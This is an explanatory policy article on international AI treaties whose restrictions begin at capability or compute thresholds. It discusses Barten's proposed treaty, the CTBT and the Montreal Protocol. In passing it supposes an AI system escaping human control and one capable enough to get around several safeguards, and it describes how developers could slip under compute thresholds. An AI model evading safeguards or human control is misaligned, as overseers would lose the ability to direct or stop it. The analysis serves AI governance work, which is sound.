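# Conditional international AI agreements that take effect at capability thresholds

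## What a conditional agreement is and what it has to settle

A conditional agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is one that states sign now but whose main restrictions take effect only if a specified condition is later met. For AI, the most important condition is a capability threshold, a specified level of what an AI system can do, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon or building its own successor with little human help. The trigger is the event that puts the restrictions into effect, for example a finding that a system has crossed the threshold. Before the trigger, the parties may already have lighter duties (reporting, testing, admitting inspectors), but they go on developing AI much as they did before.

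No treaty of this kind on AI is in force. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its duties do not depend on a capability threshold. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries have agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. President Trump, however, opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. So far there are only proposals, some older treaties on other subjects with comparable clauses, and the policies of AI companies.

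The company policies offer the simplest version of the idea. In a 2024 primer, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, called them if-then commitments. If an AI model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and must delay release or further development until it does. The primer dealt mostly with voluntary promises, which Carnegie did not expect to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. It thought regulation would have to follow, and likely international coordination too. A conditional treaty is roughly an if-then commitment that governments make to one another.

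### The five parts

Negotiators first have to define the marker that would trigger restrictions. In the Carnegie Endowment's primer, it is an AI model whose interactive advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance (greater than 10 percent, for instance) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. All of these figures are negotiable. Raising the 10 percent to 50, for example, would mean that restrictions start at a more capable model. The primer also doesn't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

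The agreement must specify who makes the determination, the formal decision that the trigger has occurred, and by what rule. Scholefield and her co-authors would give the job to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. A vote of the parties or a panel of outside experts could also do it. If the rule requires unanimity, the state whose own developers have crossed the threshold can block the decision.

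The "then" part of an if-then agreement sets out the duties that apply after the trigger. In the Carnegie example, a developer may release the model only in ways that reliably keep a determined user from extracting the dangerous advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). A developer that cannot do this is not allowed even to keep the model. A treaty could go further and halt development. If the parties leave the duties vague, they gain little from signing early, because they still have to negotiate the substance after the trigger, when everyone knows who is ahead.

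Verification is how parties check that the others comply, and much of it has to exist before the trigger because monitoring systems take years to build. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which would outlaw all nuclear explosions, gives some idea of how much states can do in advance. It opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force. Yet according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the organisation that prepares for the treaty had certified 293 of a planned 321 monitoring stations by the end of 2025. These stations detect explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and sample for radioactive traces. The organisation's budget that year was about $139 million. Robert Floyd, who heads it, told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, a Russian newspaper interview, that signatories cannot use the treaty to send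 inspectors to a suspicious site until it is in force. In the meantime, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were rehearsing an inspection in Namibia, with planted evidence.

Finally, the agreement has to settle who may leave, on what grounds and how fast. Article IX of the CTBT, as quoted in Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026), lets a party withdraw on six months' notice, with reasons, if the party itself decides that "extraordinary events" have "jeopardized its supreme interests". For AI companies, the Carnegie Endowment suggested an escape clause that would let a developer stop adhering to its commitments if someone not bound by them came close to building more capable models. That protection is sensible, but it adds a second capability threshold to the agreement, and the party that wants to leave decides whether anyone has reached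 it.

### Participation, date and capability

Treaties have long contained conditions. Mostly, though, they have been conditions that anybody can check.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) has a participation trigger. Under Article XIV, the ban takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it. The treaty had 179 parties by the end of August 2026, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), an Associated Press story in The Korea Times. But nine of the 44 had still not ratified it, so the ban, which dates from 1996, was not in force. *History of the Treaty*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists the nine as China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

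The last listed state to ratify was Indonesia, in February 2012. The count has since fallen because Russia, which ratified in 2000, withdrew its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the position of the United States, according to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group. As a signatory, Russia still may not act against the treaty's object or purpose. India objected to the entry-into-force clause during the negotiations, arguing that it had no precedent and ran contrary to customary international law. In practice, the clause lets any listed state keep the ban from taking effect for all the others.

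A date trigger is simpler, and nobody has needed to argue about whether the one in the same Article XIV was met. If the treaty was not in force three years after it opened for signature, a majority of the ratifying states could call a conference on how to bring it into force sooner. The first conference met on schedule in 1999, and the fourteenth met in 2025.

Unlike a trigger based on a count or a date, a capability trigger requires somebody to test an AI system, interpret the results and persuade governments that the interpretation is right. Many proposals avoid part of this work by using a compute threshold, a limit on the number of calculations used to train a model, because calculations can be counted. But compute is only a proxy for capability. Scholefield and colleagues treat the threshold as an "initial filter" for finding the models that deserve scrutiny, and note that it needs periodic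 revision because better algorithms reach the same capability with less computation.

The CTBT's condition governs whether the treaty enters into force at all, which is why Russia could take back its ratification without using the withdrawal clause, Article IX. A conditional AI agreement would more likely be in force from the start, with its main restrictions dormant. In the years before any trigger, its parties would then be bound by the withdrawal clause and by whatever lighter duties they had accepted.

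### Why states that disagree about timing might both sign

Governments and experts disagree widely about when very powerful AI will arrive. If an agreement restricts development today, sceptics have to accept limits because of a danger they don't expect. Under a conditional agreement, everyone commits only to what they will do if the danger appears. The Carnegie Endowment made this case for if-then commitments: people who think a dangerous capability is imminent can expect serious protections soon, while people who think it is remote can expect little more than some testing, so both can accept the same text.

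In a hypothetical example, states A and B are considering a treaty whose restrictions would make each of them lose 100 units once in effect. A sees a 60% chance that the trigger occurs within five years, and B sees a 10% chance. If the restrictions began immediately, each state would lose the full 100 units. Under the conditional treaty, A's expected loss from signing is 60 units (0.6 × 100) and B's is 10.

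To sign, a state needs a benefit as well as a low burden, so suppose each state values the other's restraint at 130 if the capability arrives. The expected net gain is then the probability times 30, which is 18 for A and 3 for B. Because the probability scales the benefit and the burden equally, it affects how much each state cares about the treaty but not whether the treaty is worth having. This seems to be the design's main strength, but some burdens begin on signature. If monitoring takes 5 units from each party whether or not the capability arrives, A still gains 13, while B loses 2 and does not sign.

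The chief objection is that B's 10% estimate will rise as AI systems get closer to the marker. When B revises it to 50% and then to 90%, B's expected cost rises from 10 to 50 and then to 90. The treaty's terms have not changed, but B now wants to leave just before they take effect.

Whether B leaves depends on why it signed. The table compares two versions of B, ignoring monitoring costs. The first values A's restraint at 130, as above. The second values it at only 70, which is less than the restrictions cost, and signed to gain 5 units of goodwill that it would lose by leaving.

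| B's estimate that the trigger will occur | Expected cost of the restrictions | Net value if restraint is worth 130 | Net value if restraint is worth 70, plus 5 for goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | +3 | +2 |
| 50% | 50 | +15 | −10 |
| 90% | 90 | +27 | −22 |

At the time of signing, the two look almost identical. Each comes out slightly ahead, and each can truthfully say that it supports the treaty. They diverge only as the trigger approaches, when one becomes more attached to the agreement and the other moves to withdraw. A long list of early signatures is therefore weak evidence that the restrictions will hold. The figures of 100, 130 and 70 can also change over time, since a state that takes the lead gives up more by stopping, a problem that formal models of racing and defection treat at length. And if B sees the trigger coming more than six months ahead, a six-month notice period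 doesn't protect the other parties, because B can leave before the restrictions apply to it.

### False alarms and late triggers

A trigger can be a false alarm, starting the restrictions when no system has the dangerous capability. It can also be missed or late, so that some system has the capability and the restrictions have not started.

Testers can miss a trigger if they fail to get a model's best performance out of it. The capability may then turn up later, when somebody prompts the model differently, trains it further or gives it better tools. A false alarm can occur when a model does well on a test because it memorised similar problems during training. The Carnegie Endowment describes both problems and doubts that anyone will ever be able to rule out fully that a given system has a dangerous capability. Scholefield and colleagues cite a statement by the UK's AI safety institute that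 evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

The ideal experiment for the weapons marker would give amateurs an AI adviser and see whether they succeed in making and releasing a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers mostly use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology. Scholefield and colleagues report researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A treaty triggered by every pass would therefore generate false alarms, while one that waited for conclusive proof would tend to take effect late.

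The two errors harm different people. A false alarm mainly harms states with leading AI developers, which give up growth and perhaps military advantage for nothing, and the people who would have used the systems. A late trigger harms whoever is exposed to the danger, including people in states that have no advanced AI industry and never signed the agreement. The leading states are therefore likely to ask for a high standard of proof, and many of the others for a low one, whatever they believe about the science.

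A conditional agreement lets states set aside their disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive, but states that disagree about how dangerous it would be will also disagree about the standard of proof. Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of 100 units, and let *L* be the extra loss from failing to act on a real capability. If the chance that the capability is present is *q*, acting is worthwhile when *q* × *L* is greater than (1 − *q*) × 100. A state that puts *L* at 900 wants to act once *q* passes 10%, while one that puts *L* at 100 waits until *q* passes 50%.

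Drafters can add a buffer, so that the duties start when tests suggest the capability is near rather than clearly present. This makes late triggers less likely but false alarms more likely. Drafters can also choose who bears the burden of proof. Righetti looks for tests that would persuade policymakers that a system is dangerous, which leaves development free until someone makes the case. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety, though they concede that the fullest version, proof that developers understand how a system reaches its conclusions, is not possible in practice. When the evidence is ambiguous, as it probably will be for a new capability, the burden of proof largely determines whether the agreement triggers too late or raises a false alarm.

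Any conditional arrangement, whether a treaty or a company's own policy, raises three questions. Who decides that the threshold has been crossed? How do the parties check that the others comply? What do they do as the threshold approaches, while they can still speed up, stop just short of it or leave?

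## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposal

Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME in November 2024. Signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came "too close to loss of control", where loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. Barten thought the AI of 2024 was far below that level, so signatories would give up little at first. He wanted the rules in advance because he thought one more breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 invention behind modern language models, might make human-level AI possible after a few months of training.

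Barten proposed that the AI safety institutes decide how close is too close, because they already knew how to evaluate models and, as public bodies, were independent of the mostly private companies that build them. He admitted that the question would remain difficult. In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues, including Barten, turned the idea into a list of treaty provisions.

### From a size filter to a pause

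The institutes would start by setting a compute threshold. They would also revise it and decide which computation counts towards it. Scholefield and colleagues do not suggest a figure. Researchers disagree about whether to count only pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data) or also later training and inference (the computation a model performs when people use it).

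Every model above the threshold would undergo audits. Institutes or other public bodies would test the model itself, with more access than an ordinary user has. With the fullest access, testers could read the model's weights, watch its internal activity and train it further to see what it can do. They would repeat the tests during development, at intervals that the institutes approve. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and its procedures for managing risk. The institutes could also demand a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk stays below a stated level.

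If the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, states must ensure that its development pauses. The risk could be loss of control, some other malfunction or malicious use.

The compute threshold determines only which developers are inspected, and a developer can stay above it for years without breaking any rule. The trigger for a pause is the institutes' judgement of capability and risk, which are harder to measure than compute. The British and American institutes set some precedent for the inspections when they jointly tested two 2024 models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although no treaty obliged anyone to act on the results.

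Barten's 2024 version, published in TIME, has states halt any potentially unsafe training, while the 2025 version has them pause only the model that the institutes have judged too risky. If an American company were three months ahead of a Chinese one and its model failed an audit, the 2025 version would let the Chinese company lawfully continue until its own model failed, which could give it three months to catch up. The American government would probably want the 2024 wording, at least in that situation.

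It is also unclear who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. The next sentence shifts it to the institutes by requiring states to act if the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk. If the tests are too ambiguous for the institutes to conclude either, it is hard to say whether training may continue.

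If Barten is right that a breakthrough could lead to human-level AI after a few months of training, an institute that tests every six months could miss the whole transition.

### The 0.002% ceiling

In TIME, Barten suggested that developers could keep building more general AI if they showed a regulator that their model's risk of loss of control was below, "say, 0.002% per year", or 1 in 50,000. He described this as the safety threshold we accept for nuclear reactors.

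The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a goal five times looser than Barten's 0.002%. An NRC policy paper gives it as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage, meaning severe damage to the reactor's fuel. Barten's figure matches a 2008 industry estimate of how often American reactors would suffer core damage in practice. If he took it from there, it is an estimate of reactor performance rather than an imposed limit. Scholefield and colleagues don't repeat Barten's figure, but they cite the NRC's goal in a footnote as an example of the quantified limits that institutes might ask developers to meet.

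Such a number would be hard to estimate for an AI system. For a reactor, engineers combine the failure rates of parts. If a pump and its backup each fail to start once in 100 attempts, both will fail together once in 10,000 attempts, provided that the failures are independent. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for loss of control. Developers don't know which safeguards would have to fail or how often they would, and the failures might well not be independent, since a system capable enough to get around one safeguard may get around the others too.

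The other method is to count accidents. If systems run for a total of *n* years without an accident, we can be 95% confident that the yearly rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below 0.002%, *n* has to be 150,000, which is equivalent to 1,500 copies of a system running for a century without losing control. Even that would be weaker evidence than the formula implies, because copies of one model share the same flaws.

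Estimates of nuclear reactor risk can differ greatly from the accident record. By 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,400 reactor-years, and 11 had suffered serious core damage. That is roughly one in 1,300 reactor-years, nearly 40 times the 2008 estimate for American plants. Older designs and accidents in other countries may explain much of the difference, but an AI regulator would have no accident record to check its estimate against.

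Researchers who work on risk thresholds share some of these doubts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of expert discussions linked to the AI Action Summit, notes under the heading "Beware the analogy" that American aviation rules limit certain catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight-hours. Participants said that similar thresholds would be hard to set for advanced AI. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) also refer to the 1-in-10,000 reactor figure, but describe methods for assessing AI risk as still in their infancy. They propose that when scientists disagree, regulators should take a reasonable range of estimates and use the most conservative ones. Suppose three teams put a model's yearly risk at 0.0001%, 0.1% and 5%. A regulator using the 5% estimate would find the model 2,500 times over Barten's ceiling, and the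 model would still be over the limit if the ceiling were moved to the NRC's figure.

Barten's ceiling also applies to each model separately. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) by the end of 2028. If all 165 were in use, each exactly at the ceiling and independent of the others, the combined risk would be about 0.33% a year, or 1 in 300. There is also little reason to accept the same probability for core damage, which can ruin a region, and human extinction, which is Barten's concern.

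The ceiling may still be useful for putting the burden of proof on developers. But it was not yet practical as a measurement by September 2026, when *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper from a technical workshop, described the existing thresholds for intolerable AI risk as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

### Disagreement, China, military models and the end of a pause

The treaty needs a rule for cases in which institutes disagree, and Scholefield and colleagues provide none. They expect that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own jurisdiction, and that the institutes would therefore need to recognise one another's results. Disagreements are likely under this arrangement because China, for example, would have to accept the American institute's findings on American models.

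If recognition of findings is automatic, each state effectively judges its own developers, but otherwise any institute can dispute a finding without having seen the evidence behind it. Public institutes are not independent of their governments, which may want their companies to win, so Barten's argument that the institutes are independent of the companies does little to solve this problem.

A more basic uncertainty is whether China has an institute that could take part. Barten listed it among the countries with an AI safety institute, but Scholefield and colleagues wrote a few months later that it had no official national one. They cite research by Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, who found five Chinese institutions that together fulfil similar functions, including a standards committee and a laboratory in Shanghai. A treaty would have to name one of the five, or a new body, whose signature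 would count as China's finding. The compute filter might be easier to agree on. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), a group of influential Chinese scholars has also advocated compute thresholds.

Scholefield and colleagues say that the treaty would "ideally" apply to military models. Their audits require access to a model's inner workings, which a defence ministry is unlikely to give to a foreign institute. The ministry might give access to its own country's institute, but rivals would then have to trust that institute's result. The filter may also miss these models, since a developer that trains them on its own government's chips may have no cloud provider to report how much computation it used.

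Finally, a pause needs a way to end, but the proposal contains no relaxation condition (a stated condition under which the parties loosen the restrictions). If a developer changes its model and asks to resume, a single rival institute could keep it idle if restarting requires all the institutes to agree, while the developer's own institute could end the pause if prolonging it requires them all to agree. States would presumably want to know which rule applies before they signed.

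### Triggers in other drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a complete treaty text, which Scholefield and colleagues credit to Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. The treaty has two compute thresholds. Above 10^21 FLOP, developers must show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. Above 10^24 FLOP, states prohibit civilian and military development and use. The cap applies as soon as the treaty enters into force, 60 days after a second state ratifies it.

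Miotti's draft also bans human-level AI, however little compute it takes. This is a capability threshold, but the draft doesn't make anyone responsible for deciding whether a system has reached it. The compute limits, by contrast, are reviewed by the parties in Geneva at least once a year, and Miotti expects them to fall as algorithms improve. The draft doesn't specify what majority is needed to change the limits.

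The proposed treaty also allows an international agency to lift the cap if it obtains "compelling evidence" that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. The parties promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating this agency, so if those talks fail, there will be no agency to lift the cap.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues sort AI systems by risk instead of compute. They propose four tiers:

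- Systems with negligible global risk need no common rules.
- Systems with manageable risk need a licence.
- Only a joint international laboratory may develop systems with "tolerable" risk.
- Nobody may develop systems with unacceptable risk until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist.

Under the draft, a scientific commission assesses how risky each type of system is, a political council decides how much risk to accept, and an adjudicator settles disputes. This seems better than asking safety institutes to do everything, since how much risk to accept is not a scientific question. The council still needs a voting rule, which the draft leaves for later. Military use would probably have a separate protocol.

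Scholefield and colleagues also collected limits from three other proposals, by Tolga Bilge, by Robert Trager and others, and by the activist group PauseAI. Bilge's proposal contains two limits.

| Proposal | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^21 FLOP | Developers must show that they follow safeguards |
| Bilge | 10^23 FLOP | Only a joint international laboratory may develop the model |
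| Trager and others | 10^24 FLOP | Firms need a licence |
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition |
| PauseAI | 10^25 FLOP | Evaluations decide whether development may continue |
| Bilge | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Prohibition |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Assessed risk, in four tiers | From no common rules to prohibition |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A compute threshold that the institutes set, then a finding of unacceptable risk | Audits, then a pause |

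The limits at which oversight begins range from 10^21 to 10^25 calculations, a factor of 10,000. An AI chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second would reach 10^21 in about a month, while reaching 10^25 in the same time would take 10,000 such chips. Inspectors would therefore have to track individual chips to enforce the lowest limit, but could concentrate on large data centres to enforce the highest. The drafters also disagree about how to treat a model at 10^24 calculations, which Trager and others would license and Miotti would ban.

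### Compute as a stand-in for capability

In July 2024 the AI researcher Sara Hooker published the best-known criticism of compute thresholds. She argued that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds are therefore "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

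Besides using better algorithms, a developer can get a capable model without crossing the compute threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a large one or by fine-tuning an existing model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train the model.

Inference is probably the hardest case, because a developer can get better results from a finished model without further training, by letting it reason for longer or by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that uses repeated attempts and longer reasoning. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, institutes would audit only the first model.

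*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cautions that performance tends to plateau, so a GPT-4-level model might make little use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute. It still concludes that inference threatens the whole approach of using training-compute thresholds. Adding inference to the threshold is not an easy fix, because the result would depend on how people use a model as well as on how its developer built it.

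Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for compute as an initial filter in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), two months before Hooker's paper. They consider it misguided to ask whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds, because the two serve different purposes. They also want regulators to study "effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for better algorithms. They would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months, more frequently than Miotti's yearly conference would allow.

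Whether Hooker's criticism is decisive depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes rules about process, such as registering a model, from rules that forbid something. Requiring a harmless model to be registered creates some unnecessary paperwork, whereas banning it deprives people of its benefits. A crude measure is therefore acceptable at the start of Scholefield and colleagues' procedure but much harder to defend as Miotti's cap.

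But calling the threshold a filter addresses only the harmless models it catches, not the dangerous ones it misses. Testers can audit a harmless model above the threshold and let it go, but nobody audits a dangerous model below it. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and if models below the threshold are not dangerous. Developers could undermine the first condition by spreading a training run across many sites, each too small to attract attention.

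Although better algorithms are a reason to keep lowering the threshold, the growing number of large models is a reason to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, 81 of them above 10^26, with more added each year than the year before. If an institute has the staff for only 20 thorough audits a year, it will be under pressure to choose the higher threshold regardless of the scientific evidence.

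One alternative is a threshold that moves with the field. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. This definition would keep an auditor's workload manageable, and it doesn't depend on how a developer achieved the performance. But it would suit a safety treaty badly, because a model that could help someone build a weapon would no longer be covered once it was more than a year behind, even though it would be just as dangerous.

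By 2026 the two sides were closer than their 2024 dispute suggests. Ansari accepts much of Hooker's argument but still calls training thresholds necessary as a pre-screen, though not sufficient. Ansari found that the EU's AI Act, the since-revoked American executive order on AI and Britain's emerging code of practice contained no obligations covering inference. Ansari then rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference. Fifteen already had a commercial technical basis, but none was adequate against a capable state that ran the models itself, which is the most important adversary for a treaty to guard against.

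Meanwhile, the proposed limits have risen. In July 2026, Founding Fuel's *Why AI needs a new safety architecture* described *The Essential Convergence*, a new report calling for a global compact on extreme AI risks, including the loss of human control. According to ICT4Peace, the report's principal author, Sundeep Waslekar of the Strategic Foresight Group, said countries could agree on 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP as the threshold for a high-risk model. Scholefield and colleagues had found in 2025 that treaty proposals generally set lower limits than national laws. Waslekar's range starts at ten times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 100,000 times Miotti's lower threshold.

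Governments are more likely to accept a high limit because it affects fewer developers, but more of the models that Hooker and Ansari worry about could fall below it. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* presents such a threshold and testing before deployment as practical tools that rival powers could share. Scholefield and colleagues wanted institutes to test models during development. The difference could be important for loss of control because a company can run a powerful model internally for months before it deploys anything to the public.

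## The Montreal Protocol: tightening limits without new ratification

Any compute threshold in a treaty will need to change, whether it starts at Miotti's 10^21 FLOP or Waslekar's 10^27. If each change is a new agreement, every state has to ratify it, and a state that dislikes the new limit can avoid it by not ratifying. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the parties can tighten an existing limit without ratification, by a decision that binds all of them, including any that voted against it.

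The Montreal Protocol first controlled chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and halons, which went into fire extinguishers.

### The adjustment procedure

The treaty's name for such a decision is an adjustment. Article 2(9) sets out the steps, which have changed little since the original text, reprinted in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990):

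1. Experts assess the evidence. Article 6 required the parties to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. At least a year before each review, the parties convene panels of scientific, environmental, technical and economic experts, who have a year to report.
2. The treaty's secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
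3. At the meeting, the parties make "every effort" to reach consensus.
4. If they fail, they vote as a last resort. An adjustment needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting.
5. The depositary (the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the official text) notifies every party. The decision binds all of them six months later, unless it specifies another date.

A party that loses the vote has to comply or leave the treaty.

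The two-thirds majority has always come with a further requirement. Under the 1987 text, the states in the majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. A few large consumers could therefore block an adjustment that nearly everyone else wanted. The London Amendment, which appears in the UN Environment Programme Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), replaced this requirement with a double majority, one among the developing countries that vote and one among the other parties that vote.

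Suppose 60 developing and 30 industrialised countries vote. The developing countries alone make up two-thirds of the votes, but they still need the votes of 16 industrialised countries. Fifteen industrialised countries can therefore block a decision, however little of the substance they use.

The Protocol gives the parties a standing power to change limits after a scientific review, but no change is automatic. The parties "may decide whether" to tighten a limit. If the panels found that ozone was disappearing twice as fast as expected, the limits would stay the same until governments met and agreed to change them. By contrast, under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, a finding by the AI safety institutes would itself oblige states to pause a model.

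One rule in the 1987 text was closer to a trigger. A 50% cut in CFCs was due in July 1998 and would apply unless two-thirds of the voting parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. If the parties had deadlocked, the cut would have taken effect, whereas a deadlock over an adjustment leaves the old limit in place. The parties replaced that cut with a faster schedule in 1990, so the rule was never tested.

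### CFCs, from a 50% cut to zero

The treaty limits production and consumption, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports. Each industrialised country's CFC limits are percentages of its 1986 levels. The parties adjusted these limits in London (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Annex I*, 1990) and again in Copenhagen (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Annex I*, 1992).

| Year | 1987 text | After London (June 1990) | After Copenhagen (November 1992) |
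|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0 |
| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0 |
| 2000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The original schedule would have let an industrialised country consume a total of 4.35 times its 1986 amount from 1994 to the end of 1999. The London schedule cut that total to 2.45 times, and the Copenhagen schedule cut it to 0.5 times, excluding exemptions. Two decisions made without ratification removed nearly 90% of the consumption originally allowed in those six years.

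The London adjustment loosened the original schedule in one respect. It dropped the 20% cut due in July 1993, so the limit was higher for 18 months than it would have been under the original text. Parties to an AI treaty with the same power to adjust limits could also use it to relax them as well as to tighten them.

In London, the parties agreed to end both production and consumption of CFCs by 2000. This was stricter than at least one proposal they had received, which would have ended production by the end of the century but allowed some consumption until 2005, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Final Report* on a preparatory meeting. The parties also agreed to revisit the schedule in 1992 with the aim of speeding it up. India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* attributes the Copenhagen decision to reports that ozone loss had accelerated.

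Even after the limits fell to zero, the parties could approve production for uses they agreed were essential. Industrialised countries could also make a limited amount to supply developing countries, which had ten more years to comply.

The parties also tightened limits on methyl bromide, a pesticide. In 1995 they agreed to end its use in industrialised countries by 2010, again with exceptions, and two years later they brought the date forward to 2005 (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, and the later decisions published with it).

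### New substances need an amendment

An adjustment can change the numbers only for substances that the treaty already covers. To add a substance, the parties must adopt an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A sentence in the 1987 text seemed to let additions take effect by a two-thirds vote, but the London Amendment deleted it.

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 shows how much slower the process is when new limits need ratification. It limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs don't damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments negotiated for seven years before adopting the amendment, and it entered into force in January 2019, according to a draft of the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). In November 2026, ten years after its adoption, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties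 had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The other 22, including Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine, had no duty to limit HFCs.

In 2007, the parties sped up the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a less ozone-depleting replacement for CFCs. They could do this by an adjustment, recorded in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6*, because the treaty already covered HCFCs. The old schedule only required developing countries to freeze consumption at its 2015 level and end it in 2040. The new schedule froze consumption in 2013 and then reduced it in steps. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in *Montreal Adjustment* that this would cut developing countries' HCFC emissions by 58%.

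The adjustment procedure has two limits. First, an adjustment to a substance added by amendment binds only states that accepted the amendment, so the slower amendment procedure has to come first. Second, governments still have to turn the new limit into rules for their own companies. The United States had to cut HCFCs by 75% from 1 January 2010, and its rule allocating allowances to companies appeared in the Federal Register (2009) on 15 December, about two weeks before the deadline and more than two years after the parties' decision.

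Drafters of an AI treaty would have to decide which changes adjust an existing limit and which are more like adding a new substance. Lowering a training threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP looks like an adjustment, while extending the treaty to inference looks more like adding a substance. If the drafters want the quick procedure to cover inference, they have to include it from the start, possibly with a limit so high that it affects nobody yet. They could easily do this for inference, but not for a technique that nobody has thought of.

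### Raising output before the limits apply

A limit based on a country's own past output favours countries that produced a lot in the baseline years. Suppose a country makes 100 units of a chemical a year and raises this to 130 during the baseline years. A freeze then allows it 130 units, and a 35% cut leaves it with 84.5 instead of 65. It keeps some advantage until the limit reaches zero.

The 1987 drafters chose 1986 as the baseline year, which was already over, so countries mostly could not raise their output to get a higher baseline. A country could add the output of unfinished factories only if it had started or contracted for them before 16 September 1987, the day the treaty opened for signature, and had provided for them in national legislation before 1987. Developing countries had a later baseline for CFCs, their average from 1995 to 1997, capped at 0.3 kilograms per person.

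The parties were less careful with HCFCs. In September 2007 they set the baseline for developing countries at the average of 2009 and 2010 levels, which gave producers more than a year to prepare. In its briefing for the negotiations, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had asked for a 2007 baseline "in order to prevent spiralling HCFC production" (EIA, 2007).

A factsheet from the US atmospheric agency, NOAA (2010), reports that developing countries' output of HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, grew substantially over the previous decade. But much of that growth came before the parties had chosen the baseline, and the factsheet was published in January 2010, too early to show whether output jumped in the baseline years.

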